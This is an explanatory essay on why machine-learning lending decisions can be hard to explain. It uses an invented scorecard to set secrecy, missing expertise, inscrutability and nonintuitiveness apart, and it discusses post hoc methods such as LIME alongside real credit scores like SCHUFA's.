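# Unexplained statistical relationships and unavailable explanations in machine-learning decisions

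## What a machine-learning decision is, and three ways to ask why it was made

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. The rules rely on statistical relationships, in which some fact about past cases went together with some outcome often enough to be useful for prediction. People can usually see why the two should go together, but when they can't, a lender may be able to state the relationship precisely without knowing what produces it.

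That situation is easy to confuse with others in which people can't understand a decision, such as when a company keeps its rule secret or the rule is too long for anyone to read through. A small example helps to distinguish them.

### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 completed loans (all numbers in this example are invented). Each record contains facts about the borrower and the application, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A fact used to predict repayment is called a feature. The lender's analysts pick four: missed payments, the size of the loan relative to income, length of residence, and the day of the week on which the applicant filed. They include the day only because the computer system already records it on every application, so trying it takes no extra work.

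The analysts then feed 8,000 of the records to a training program. The program starts with arbitrary points for each feature, uses them to predict who will default, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, and adjusts the points slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until further adjustments no longer reduce them. This process is called training, and the resulting rule is the model. The analysts keep back the other 2,000 records to check that the model also predicts well for borrowers whose records were not used in training.

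Here the model is short enough to print:

| Feature | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none | 40 |
| | one | 25 |
| | two or more | 0 |
| Loan as a share of yearly income | under 20% | 35 |
| | 20% to 40% | 20 |
| | over 40% | 5 |
| Length of residence | two years or more | 15 |
| | under two years | 5 |
| Day of filing | Tuesday to Sunday | 10 |
| | Monday | 0 |

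An applicant's points add up to a score between 10 and 100. In this model the odds of default are one to six at a score of 60, and they halve with every ten points above that:

odds of default = (1/6) × 2^((60 − score)/10)

About 14 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 60 default, compared with about 8 in every 100 with a score of 70. The lender needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. It picks 65, where roughly one borrower in ten defaults, and lends only to applicants who score 65 or higher.

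*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018, *Fordham Law Review*) describes statistical credit scoring in much the same steps. Each item of information about a consumer earns points, and the lender decides based on the total. Such scoring is older than machine learning, and linear models (roughly, those that add up a fixed weight for each feature) remain common in industry. Other models may take in thousands of features and combine them in ways too complex to set out in a table, but they use features, a score and a threshold in the same way.

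The institution sets the threshold, though people tend to attribute it to the computer. Selbst and Barocas imagine one creditor that automatically rejects every applicant with a predicted likelihood of default above 50 percent, and a local credit union that refers everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. They acknowledge in a note that real credit does not typically work this way. Still, two institutions could use the same model on the same applicant and reach different decisions, and nothing inside the model would explain the difference.

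An applicant, Mara, has missed one payment (25 points), wants to borrow 30% of her yearly income (20), has lived in the same flat for six years (15) and applied on a Monday (0). Her score is 60, and the lender turns her down.

### What Mara might be asking

She writes back to ask why. Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, attributes much of the frustration in this debate to people meaning different things when they ask for an explanation. Mara could mean at least three different things by her question.

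She may want to know **why this outcome**, that is, how the facts about her produced a refusal. The lender can answer in full, and anyone with the table can check the answer by hand. Her points were 25, 20, 15 and 0, for a total of 60, and the threshold is 65. If she had filed on a Tuesday, she would have scored 70 and received the loan. Either a clean payment record or a request for less than a fifth of her income would have raised her score to 75.

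Or she may want to know **why this rule**, meaning how the lender arrived at this table and threshold rather than others. The answer is a history of data and choices. The analysts trained the program on the lender's past loans, told it to predict default, and let it use the day of filing because the day was already in the records. A manager chose the threshold of 65. Monday earns no points because 144 of the 1,200 training loans with a Monday application ended in default (12%), compared with 408 of the other 6,800 (6%). The gap hardly narrowed when the analysts compared borrowers who were alike on the other three features, and it appeared again in the 2,000 loans they had kept out of training.

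Each of those choices could have been different. Selbst and Barocas point out that a firm focused on profit might train its model to predict expected profit per applicant, while a more cautious firm would predict the likelihood of default. Developers also choose which examples to collect, how to label them, what to do with outliers, which learning method to use and how much to tune it. Most of these choices leave no visible trace in the finished model, so Mara could not find them by studying the table.

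A toy case from Friedler (2023), in *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning Algorithms*, shows how much a model's decisions can depend on its training examples. The task is to tell real names from false ones, and one feature is whether the name contains a dictionary word. The training data has four names: Sorelle Friedler and Barack Obama, which contain no dictionary word and are labelled real, and Lady Gaga and Big Bird, which do and are labelled false. A model trained on only these four could reasonably learn the rule that a dictionary word marks a false name. That rule would wrongly reject Dana Lone Hill, because no real name in the training data happened to contain a dictionary word. Friedler therefore separates the question of how a model reaches its decisions, for one person or for everybody, from the question of how somebody made the model.

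The history of the lender's table is easy to follow. This is much harder for neural networks, which are built from many simple connected units whose settings are all adjusted at once during training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", which concerns the function a network ends up with, from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that led to it. On this account, learning opacity remains even with full access to the learning process. Because the function is a direct product of that process, understanding the process better would most likely help us understand the function too.

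The third question is **why this pattern**. Mara has seen the arithmetic and heard the history, but she may still ask why people who file on a Monday default twice as often. This is a question about borrowers and the world they live in, and the lender does not know the answer. The difference was in the records and has held up since.

A real answer would be, for example, that a comparison website advertises the lender on Sunday nights to people whom other lenders have just refused, and most of them apply the next morning. If this were true and the lender had checked it, Mara would have learned what produces the relationship. She would also have a good objection, since she did not come through the website. But this explanation is only a guess, and it is easy to invent one for either result. If Mondays had turned out to be the safe days, someone could have said that organised people deal with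 their finances at the start of the week.

### How a complete answer can leave the puzzle standing

The lender's answer fully explained the outcome but did not explain the pattern. Even with the points to six decimal places, or the scores of all 10,000 past borrowers, Mara would still not know why the Monday loans went bad. She can see from the table that she would get the money if she filed again on Tuesday. Her score would rise by ten points and her predicted odds of default would halve, but her income, debts and habits would be the same, so it is hard to believe that waiting a day would make her a safer borrower.

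The history of the rule gets a little closer to an explanation. It shows that the missing ten points come from the 12% and the 6%, which explains why the Monday row is in the table, but it does not explain those two percentages. Selbst and Barocas insist that the presence of a pattern in the training data cannot sufficiently explain why a decision is made the way it is.

An explanation of a decision can also be unavailable when the statistical relationship behind it is understood. Most people understand roughly why borrowers who have missed payments before are more likely to miss them again. A lender could explain that pattern well and still refuse to tell Mara her score.

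Selbst and Barocas divide the questions slightly differently, into why a decision was reached, how decisions are made in general, and why they are made that way. In a slide presentation, Selbst (2023) shortens these to "what", "how" and "why", and acknowledges that the "what" and the "how" are not always clearly separable in practice. That is true of the loan example, where anyone who has the general rule and Mara's details can work out her result. Their "why" covers both the choices developers made and whatever lies behind the statistical relationships, and a lender can know one without the other. It might have documented every choice it made about the model but not know what explains the Monday relationship, or it might understand that relationship fully but have no record of who chose 65 as the threshold, or on what grounds.

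### Where the four complaints come from

People who object to machine-learning decisions seldom say which of these questions they want answered. What they say is that the system is opaque, or a black box. Four different complaints hide behind such words, and the loan example can be bent to fit each of them:

- **Secrecy:** the lender will not show Mara the table, or does not tell her that it scores applicants at all.
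- **Missing expertise:** the lender publishes the model, but as computer code, and Mara has never learned to read code.
- **Inscrutability:** the model has three thousand features that all affect one another, and the lender's own engineers cannot follow it either.
- **Nonintuitiveness:** the model is the little table above, Mara follows every line of it, and the Monday row makes no sense to her or to anybody else.

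Three of the four forms of opacity come from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises her, she distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce when they operate at scale. She separated them because they call for different remedies, some technical and some not, and anyone who treats them as the same is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

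Selbst and Barocas say they "adapt and extend" this list. They keep secrecy and the need for specialised knowledge, but note that neither is peculiar to algorithms, since people have long had to accept decisions made on hidden or technical grounds. They think machine learning is set apart by inscrutability, which corresponds to the complexity in Burrell's third form, and nonintuitiveness, which they add. In their view, earlier writers conflated these two properties. Some models defy understanding even when they are open to inspection, while others are fully understandable but rest on relationships that defy intuition.

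They attribute part of the confusion to vocabulary. Writers on algorithms had been using "opaque", "black box", "unintelligible" and "based on correlation rather than causality" more or less interchangeably, or as if their meanings overlapped. Critics who disliked a strange relationship therefore tended to ask for more disclosure, or complain about mere correlation, when they actually wanted decisions based on relationships people already find sensible.

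Another, deeper reason is how people read a rule. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between a description of a model and a judgment on it. Readers see why the row for missed payments makes sense as soon as they read it, so they naturally suppose that the description alone was enough to show them this, and that an intelligible model will always be a sensible one. The Monday row is described just as clearly, but readers still can't see why it makes sense. The mistake is easier to make because the two problems come in a fixed order. People have to be able to follow a model before they can find it intuitive, so making models easier to follow looks like progress on both problems, even where it is progress on only one.

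An early summary of Burrell, Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), shows how the two could be mistaken for one. It attributes her third form to a fundamental mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world. That phrase would fit Mara's puzzle about Mondays. But the summary then explains the mismatch entirely by size and messiness, citing code that large teams have cobbled together, enormous numbers of examples and properties, and a set of rules that changes during training. A ten-row table is neither large nor messy, so by this explanation it would count as transparent.

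Others have since extended Burrell's list. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies it to the governance of AI and adds three types of opacity, which arise when standards bodies translate norms into technical terms, when the governed system behaves strategically, and when the regulated company is also its own regulator. None of these covers a rule that everyone can read but nobody can explain. Burrell holds that distinct forms of opacity need distinct remedies, which is a good case for listing this problem separately. The lender could publish its table, teach Mara to read code and reduce the model to the single row about Mondays, and she would still not know why Mondays count against her.

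## Secrecy and missing expertise

Mara's lender showed her its whole table, which many lenders would not do. A lender can hide that it scores people at all, or it can admit to scoring them but hide how the score works. Selbst and Barocas treat these as separate concerns.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government wrote: "There must be no personal-data record-keeping systems whose very existence is secret." Most privacy laws derive from the code that contains this sentence. Yet Selbst and Barocas note that companies compute many scores that consumers have never heard of, often because the companies sell the scores to other businesses and never deal with the consumers themselves. People who don't know a score exists can't ask for an explanation of it.

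Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that their decision rule is a trade secret or that people would game it. These arguments might justify hiding the rule, but not the system's existence. A competitor learns almost nothing from hearing that a lender scores its applicants, and applicants can't manipulate a score just by knowing it exists.

### Trade secrets and gaming

The argument for trade secrecy is that it protects investment. The lender paid analysts to turn 10,000 loan records into ten rows of points, and a competitor who obtained the table could use it immediately for free. If lenders expected this to happen, fewer would pay for the work. This concern is legitimate, but a company's secrecy about a rule is weak evidence of the rule's value, because the law encourages secrecy. As Selbst and Barocas point out, only firms that deliberately restrict access to a method can claim trade-secret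 protection for it.

One compromise would be to publish the rule and protect the work behind it. bank und markt (2018), a German banking journal, quotes a minority opinion from an expert report that proposed to show consumers every feature in a score and its relative weight, while keeping the score's development and programming secret. For a short scorecard this gives nearly everything away, since the product consists of the points. Telling each applicant only her own points would not help the lender much either, because three applicants with suitably different records could compare their letters and work out all ten rows of Mara's table. With a rule this simple, somebody has to choose between the company's interest and the applicant's. According to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, companies can no longer settle the matter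 with a blanket appeal to trade secrecy.

Gaming a score means changing its inputs without changing what it is meant to predict. Defending credit checks in an interview with the University of Oldenburg, Taeger expected that if the calculation became public, businesses would charge insolvent customers to improve their scores, making the whole system worthless. SCHUFA, the credit bureau most Germans deal with, used to give a similar reason for secrecy. In 2022 it explained which factors entered its score but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022).

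The gaming argument is stronger for some features than for others. Selbst and Barocas observe that people have a good reason to manipulate a feature only if they expect to gain more than they give up, and that some features lie outside their control. They add that a change in behaviour may really change the risk, in which case it is hardly gaming. An applicant who pays her bills on time for two years to earn 40 points from Mara's lender has become more reliable. Applicants cannot quickly acquire six years in the same flat. But waiting until Tuesday is easy and changes nothing about the borrower. If all the Monday applicants waited, their 144 defaults would join the other 408, the default rate for the remaining days would rise from 6% to 6.9%, and the day of filing would no longer help predict who defaults. The gaming argument therefore gives the lender a reason to hide the day of filing or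 drop it, but little reason to hide the other features.

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score whose calculation it publishes. vzbv reports that some consumers have told advice centres they now feel forced to consider the score before changing provider or signing a contract. These consumers are adapting their behaviour to the published rule, but they are trying to avoid losing points and are not the insolvent customers Taeger had in mind. Whether this makes the score less predictive will become clear only as borrowers repay or default.

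### Who can read the rule

A person who receives the rule may still lack the expertise to understand it, even if the same page is plain to someone else. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) illustrates this with a red car. Someone who asks why the car is red could be told that it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, or that the dealer had no cars in other colours. Both reasons can be true, but which of them explains anything depends on what the person already knows and what she wants to do with the answer. Readers also need time. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who has access to a system's documentation but no realistic chance to read it during acute care.

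People who want accountability from software often demand its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Reading code takes some training in programming, and Selbst and Barocas doubt that such training is always enough. Machine learning makes this harder because the code contains very little of the rule. The lender's training program has steps such as "compare the prediction with what the borrower did and adjust the points slightly". The 40 points for a clean payment record appear nowhere in it, and another bank that ran the same program on its own loans would get a different table. An applicant who obtained the code and hired a programmer to read it would learn how the lender searched for a rule, but not the rule it found.

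The rule is in the numbers that training produces, which computer scientists call weights (like the points in Mara's table). Working them out by reading the code and the training records together isn't practical either. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that just changing the order of a program's training examples can change the finished model substantially. Anyone who wants the weights has to run the training again under the same conditions or get them from the company.

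### A test for both problems

Trying the obvious remedies for secrecy and missing expertise can show which problem a person has. If the institution publishes everything it has about the rule and she can then follow how it produced her result, her difficulty was secrecy. If she still can't follow it, but an honest expert with the right training, enough time and no stake in the outcome can make it clear to her, she lacked expertise. If the expert can't follow it either, her difficulty has another cause.

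SCHUFA's old score comes close to a pure case of secrecy. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), people who asked about their score received a good deal of general information, a figure such as 99.62% and an outline of the method, for example "logistic regression", but not which facts counted or how heavily. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. SCHUFA used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, but a patient person who had the weights could have worked through a sum of that kind in an afternoon.

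The new score has twelve criteria. SCHUFA says that each criterion earns points, that the points add up to a total between 100 and 999, and that consumers see the same score as companies. vzbv reviewed detailed case reports from consumer advice centres for the score's first months, March to May 2026. The cases can't show how common any complaint is, but they do show what kinds of problems remain after disclosure. Some people still faced secrecy when they asked where a stored fact came from, or why their rating had dropped, and received general remarks or no reply. Other complaints had nothing to do with secrecy. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances, so they had evidently seen the criterion and understood it well enough to object.

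People also have to see and understand what is disclosed. Two days after the launch, Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reported on a survey that found most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood the logic behind it.

For missing expertise, imagine that Mara's lender had published its rule the way a statistician would write it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −4.564 + 1.040 × (one missed payment) + 2.773 × (two or more missed payments) + 1.040 × (loan 20% to 40% of income) + 2.079 × (loan over 40% of income) + 0.693 × (residence under two years) + 0.693 × (filed on a Monday)

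Here p is the probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose p is above 11%. Each bracket counts as 1 if it fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. For Mara, z is −4.564 + 1.040 + 1.040 + 0.693 = −1.791, so p is 14% and she gets no loan.

This is the same rule as in the table, but a reader who doesn't know what an exponential is cannot use it. An expert could explain it in ten minutes, perhaps starting with the fact that 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so filing on a Monday doubles the odds of default. A company can also reduce the need for an expert by choosing a notation that more people can read. SCHUFA says it replaced percentages with points for clarity, because consumers can recalculate points themselves.

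Now suppose the lender replaces the table with a neural network of fifty million weights and publishes all of them, along with the code and the training records. Anyone with a suitable computer can enter Mara's details and get the same refusal, or change Monday to Tuesday and see whether the result changes. But Mara's expert opens the file and finds fifty million numbers, with no row for missed payments. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a model in principle may fail to do so in practice because it has too many weights and connections to examine.

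She faces the prediction opacity and learning opacity described earlier, which Hatherley calls "inference opacity" and "training opacity". More disclosure won't help her, because the lender has hidden nothing. She already has the expertise, but the rule is too complex for anyone to follow.

Publishing weights can work well for a small model, which is why Wood and Rebera exempt small models from their argument. The lender's table is a model with ten published weights, and Mara read it without help. A partial release of the large network would leave it partly secret as well as complex. If the lender published the weights without the training records or its design choices, the expert could run the model but couldn't find out which loans it had learned from.

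### Whether machine learning makes a difference

Selbst and Barocas argue that neither secrecy nor missing expertise is peculiar to algorithms. They support the claim about secrecy by looking at firms' motives. A firm has the same motive to guard a handwritten rule as a learned one, unless learned rules are unusually expensive to develop or bring an unusual advantage. A firm may also want to stop people from gaming its rule, but people try to game any fixed procedure, and nobody can say in general whether learned ones are easier to game. SCHUFA's old score supports the argument, since the secrecy there concerned a long-established statistical method.

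Scale makes secrecy more harmful, but it doesn't make it a new problem. Hatherley notes that a machine-learning system can influence millions of decisions simultaneously, while a human expert affects far fewer. But SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, and it reached that scale without needing a neural network.

The objection that learned rules keep changing is harder to answer. Developers retrain models because the world changes and no longer matches the original training data. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't say, on inspection, why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor's experience of when to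 trust the system may no longer apply. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and a machine-learning system dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the people got used to the new version.

Announcing every update would not solve this, because users would get too many trivial notices. Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways users can lose track of changes. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or the record is in documents that the user can't get at in time, or it is too technical or detailed for her to use. They propose that developers measure a system continuously and sort the results into a few levels. In their toy example, the levels depend only on accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A system that loses a little accuracy but stays above 0.9 remains at the top level, while one that falls below 0.9 moves down. Changes within a level can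 also matter to users, so the developer would disclose those that pass a further threshold.

Hatherley accepts that human experts can do similar damage when they change their minds, as can committees when they revise their guidelines. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. He replies that doctors can ask a human expert why the advice has changed, and that even a minor update can dramatically alter a machine-learning system's outputs. The first reply is weak when applied to guidelines, since a doctor can't question a document. The second is better, but it applies mainly to complex models.

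When a simple rule is updated, secrecy about the old version can keep people from learning why their results changed. SCHUFA's new score, which a paper of the German parliament, the Bundestag, calls "NextGen Score 1.0", changed people's ratings. One consumer in the cases that vzbv collected complained that the old system had still moved people up a grade and that the new one lowered their rating sharply a day later. An expert with the weights of both versions could show this person which criteria had made the difference, but SCHUFA's customers never received the old weights.

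Frequent updates make both remedies go out of date sooner. A lender that retrains its model every month has to publish it every month, and an expert who had mastered the last version has to start again. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. Even with unlimited time, Mara's expert could only run two published versions of the fifty-million-weight network on the same applicants and list everyone whose result differed. She couldn't explain the differences, because she can't follow either version on its own.

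## Rules too complex to follow

The network that Mara's expert could not understand is an example of what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can understand them by inspecting them. Selbst and Barocas test for this using what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, which is whether a person could practically run the model in her head.

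The lender's ten-row table passes easily, because anyone who knows an applicant's four facts can add up the points and state the decision. Selbst and Barocas also allow for partial simulation, where a person knows how some of the inputs move the output but can't work out the whole. If the table had three thousand rows and still only added up points, nobody could do the sum mentally, but Mara could look up any row and see what it contributed to her score. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reports two terms from the philosopher John Zerilli that fit this case. A model is intelligible if people can decipher its parts and how they relate, and fathomable if they can see straight away how it gets from features to outputs. The long table would be intelligible but not fathomable, and the network is neither.

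Whether a rule is too complex to follow depends on who is trying to follow it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each feature contributes to the prediction. They are unsure whether logistic regression qualifies, because readers need to understand odds and logarithms, and they conclude that interpretability is a matter of degree. Some of this vagueness comes from treating a lack of expertise as complexity, but the boundary would be unclear even among experts, because some can keep more in mind than others.

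### Where the complexity comes from

Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can simulate a model: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality.

In a linear relationship, the output changes at a steady rate as the input changes. A lender's scoring rule would be nonlinear if it deducted one point for the first missed payment and doubled the deduction for each further one. The arithmetic is simple, yet few people would guess that the rule deducts 512 points for the tenth missed payment.

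A monotonic relationship always runs in the same direction. Suppose the points for length of residence rose for three years, fell for the next three and then rose again. A tenant in her fourth year could not tell from the pattern of the first three years whether staying longer would help her.

Continuity means that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Mara's own table is not continuous. On an income of 30,000 a year, a loan of 5,999 gets 35 points and a loan of 6,000 gets 20, so borrowing one more unit of currency nearly triples the predicted odds of default.

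Dimensionality is the number of variables. People can draw a relationship between two variables on paper and picture one among three, but nobody can visualise a relationship among four or more.

The table has four features and is nonlinear, since the first missed payment subtracts 15 points and the second subtracts 25. It is still easy to use because the points for each feature don't depend on the others. Rules become hard to follow much faster when features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the others.

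If a model uses 20 yes-or-no features and each acts separately, a reader has 20 numbers to learn. If each pair can also have its own effect, there are 190 more (20 × 19 / 2). If every combination of the 20 features can matter, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and reading them at one per second would take about 12 days without a break. With 30 features it would take 34 years. The lender's 10,000 loans would cover less than 1% of the combinations of 20 features, so a model that responds to all of them has to extrapolate for nearly every one.

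### Features without a name

Besides being complex, a program may rely on features that people would not use to explain the same decision. In a 2016 article, Burrell examined two small programs, one of which recognises handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of each pixel in an image as input, and each unit in a "hidden" layer combines these values in its own way before the program gives an answer. A person explaining how she recognised an 8 would probably mention its two loops. Burrell displayed the hidden units as pictures and found light and dark patches that did not correspond to loops, straight strokes or any other such part of a digit.

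Her other program filters spam. Each feature is a word with a weight, and some of the heaviest weights belong to everyday words such as "our" and "click". Anyone can read the list, but people recognise spam by its type, such as a letter from a supposed official who needs help moving a fortune. The filter adds up the words' weights without regard to what the message is about.

The two obstacles can occur separately. Someone could shrink the digit program to three hidden units, work through it by hand, and still have no word for what any unit detects. A spam filter with enough interacting words would be impossible to follow even though its features are all ordinary words. Selbst and Barocas count nameless features as part of inscrutability in the broad sense, but they worry less about them in areas like credit, where experts usually craft the features.

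### Opaque to whom

Philosophers often use a wider term, epistemic opacity. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The same process can be opaque to one person but not to another, and can become clear to someone over time. The definition therefore covers secrecy, missing expertise and inscrutability without distinguishing them. It does not obviously cover the puzzle about Mondays, because Mara already knows every element of the process that refused her.

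The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three ways a computation can be transparent. Algorithmic transparency means knowing which high-level rules turn the input into the output. Structural transparency means knowing how the program carries out those rules, and runtime transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran it on particular data. Duede explains that neural networks lack the first two because their algorithms develop during training instead of being chosen by programmers. The programmers therefore don't know what the algorithm is and can't say how the weights carry it out.

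Müller distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. In shallow opacity, the affected person doesn't know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either. Deep opacity is ignorance that no expert could remove, and Müller's examples concern data more than decision rules. People have released databases they believed were anonymous, and others later found ways to identify the individuals. Nobody can know in advance what a future method or a second database will reveal. Deep opacity is therefore not an extreme degree of inscrutability. Mara can follow the lender's table completely, but neither she nor the lender can know what someone might learn about her by combining her filing day and length of residence with other records.

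### Why training is hard to understand

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* gives three reasons why it is difficult to understand a network by observing its training. All three also apply to complex systems in nature.

Small differences between the starting weights can grow into large differences later. The paper compares this to a ball placed on the ridge of a roof, where the slightest displacement can decide which side it rolls down. Training also involves feedback. The program computes each adjustment from weights that earlier adjustments produced, so it is hard to trace a final weight to any one step. Finally, the outcome is sensitive to the training data. According to the paper, removing these properties would fundamentally change how such systems learn, so some of the opacity may be unavoidable.

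This doesn't apply to all of machine learning. The lender's table, for example, came from a method with a single best answer, which the program approaches from any starting point. Sensitivity also doesn't rule out every kind of understanding. Anyone can see that the ball will end up on the ground, even though nobody can say which way it will roll. The paper deliberately leaves "understanding" undefined, and its argument is much stronger for the exact path of the weights than for general regularities in training.

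### Ranking the features afterwards

If nobody can follow a model, a company can build a simpler model that imitates it and show people the simpler one instead. Computer scientists call this a post hoc explanation. Babic and Cohen focus on LIME, a leading method by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, which imitates the model only for cases close to one particular case.

Suppose the lender's network predicts a 28% chance of default for an applicant named Tomas, who has missed a payment, wants a large loan and has recently moved. The lender refuses anyone above 11%. With everything else about Tomas held fixed, the network gives these (invented) predictions:

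| Facts present | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 5% |
| Missed payment | 9% |
| Large loan | 6% |
| Recent move | 8% |
| Missed payment, large loan | 25% |
| Missed payment, recent move | 12% |
| Large loan, recent move | 9% |
| All three | 28% |

A real model has far too many combinations to list, so LIME works from a sample:

1. It describes the case in readable features that are either present or absent.
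2. It switches features off in various combinations and records the network's prediction for each altered case.
3. It gives more weight to altered cases that are closer to the original. In this example, every feature switched off halves the weight.
4. It looks for a simple formula, usually a sum, that comes as close as possible to the network's predictions.
5. The features with the largest numbers in that formula go to the top of the list.

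In symbols, LIME picks the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered cases, f is the network, π is the closeness weight and Ω is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. For Tomas, using all eight cases and no penalty, the result in percentage points is

g = −1.7 + 14 × (missed payment) + 11 × (large loan) + 3 × (recent move)

The formula gives Tomas 26.3%, close to the network's 28%, and correctly ranks the missed payment first. If Tomas had a clean payment record, the network would give him 9% and he would get the loan. But from the formula, he might reasonably conclude that a clean record would take only 14 points off his 28% and still leave him above the threshold. The formula spreads the joint effect of a missed payment and a large loan over both features, so it understates what he would gain by removing either.

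The formula does worse as a general rule. If an applicant had only the missed payment but matched Tomas in everything else, the network would give her 9% and she would get a loan. Tomas's formula gives her 12.3%, so she would be refused.

Short lists can also mislead when many small things matter. Imagine that two facts each add one percentage point to an applicant's predicted risk, and two hundred others each add a tenth of a point. A list of the two most important features would be perfectly correct, but it would account for only 2 of the 22 points. (Lenders who owe applicants a few reasons for a refusal face the same difficulty.)

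A ranking of features can describe the model correctly and still mislead readers about the world. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and trains a model to predict body weight from the scale reading and the weight of the clothes. The best rule subtracts the weight of the clothes from the reading, so the two features get equally large coefficients, one positive and one negative. The weight of the clothes may have no statistical relationship with the wearer's body weight, and be useful only because it corrects the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Someone who read the ranking as a list of things related to body weight would look for a link between heavy clothes and high body weight. The Monday row is different because Monday loans also have higher default rates in the raw records.

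### The case against post hoc explanations

Babic and Cohen make similar complaints using an imaginary law school that admits students on their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the admission test. They invent data for 150 applicants, fit a straight-line rule and a small neural network, and then approximate the network with another straight line. The approximation and the network nearly agree around an LSAT score of 165. At 175, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough under the approximation, but the network requires about 3.4. A rejected applicant who relied on the approximation could therefore aim for too low a grade average.

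LIME produces a new line for each case, so a defender would answer that nobody should use one applicant's line for another. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because if every applicant gets a different formula, none of the formulas can be the rule that the school applied to everybody. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but add that they don't mean to treat the algorithm as a person.

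Even one applicant can receive several explanations, because someone has to choose how to measure closeness and complexity, and neither choice follows from the mathematics. For example, if each switched-off feature cut an altered case's weight to a quarter instead of a half, the missed payment in Tomas's formula would count for 16 points instead of 14, although the network had not changed.

This criticism is convincing when people use the formula to plan or to judge whether a decision was justified, but less so when the ranking is only a hint that someone will check by other means. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots, called the signature, from their geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians then measured which geometric properties its accuracy depended on most, and used the three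 that stood out to form a conjecture, which they had to prove by ordinary mathematics. If the ranking had been wrong, they would have lost some time.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further, arguing that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations. Their position paper lists thirteen problems with the field. One of its central arguments is that any post hoc explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if the explanatory model matched the black box completely, people could read that model instead and there would be no black box left to explain. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

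The dilemma leaves out approximations whose errors somebody has measured. Tomas's formula is unfaithful, but the table shows the size of its error in each of the eight cases. With thousands of features nobody could check every case, but a company could test a large sample and publish how often its explanations agree with the model. Afroogh and colleagues accept that developers can use the techniques to find faults. They also cite a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, in which Hoffman found that explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them help people most, and that few systems offer them.

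### Whether inscrutability is a choice

The lender chose to replace its table with a network. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deploy one must have decided that it was fit for some purpose, and others can examine that purpose, the design and the tests. He notes that aircraft systems are also complex, yet their makers give robust safety guarantees. If an organisation applies a learning program to its data without asking what the result should capture, Kroll considers the resulting inscrutability a choice, possibly made out of laziness, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

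Kroll is right about responsibility, but his argument changes what people are supposed to understand. Mara's expert might learn the network's purpose, design history and error rate, and still be unable to work out why it refused one applicant and accepted another. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, but he thinks this often doesn't matter, provided that people have validated the system carefully. That may be a good policy, but it means giving up on following the rule.

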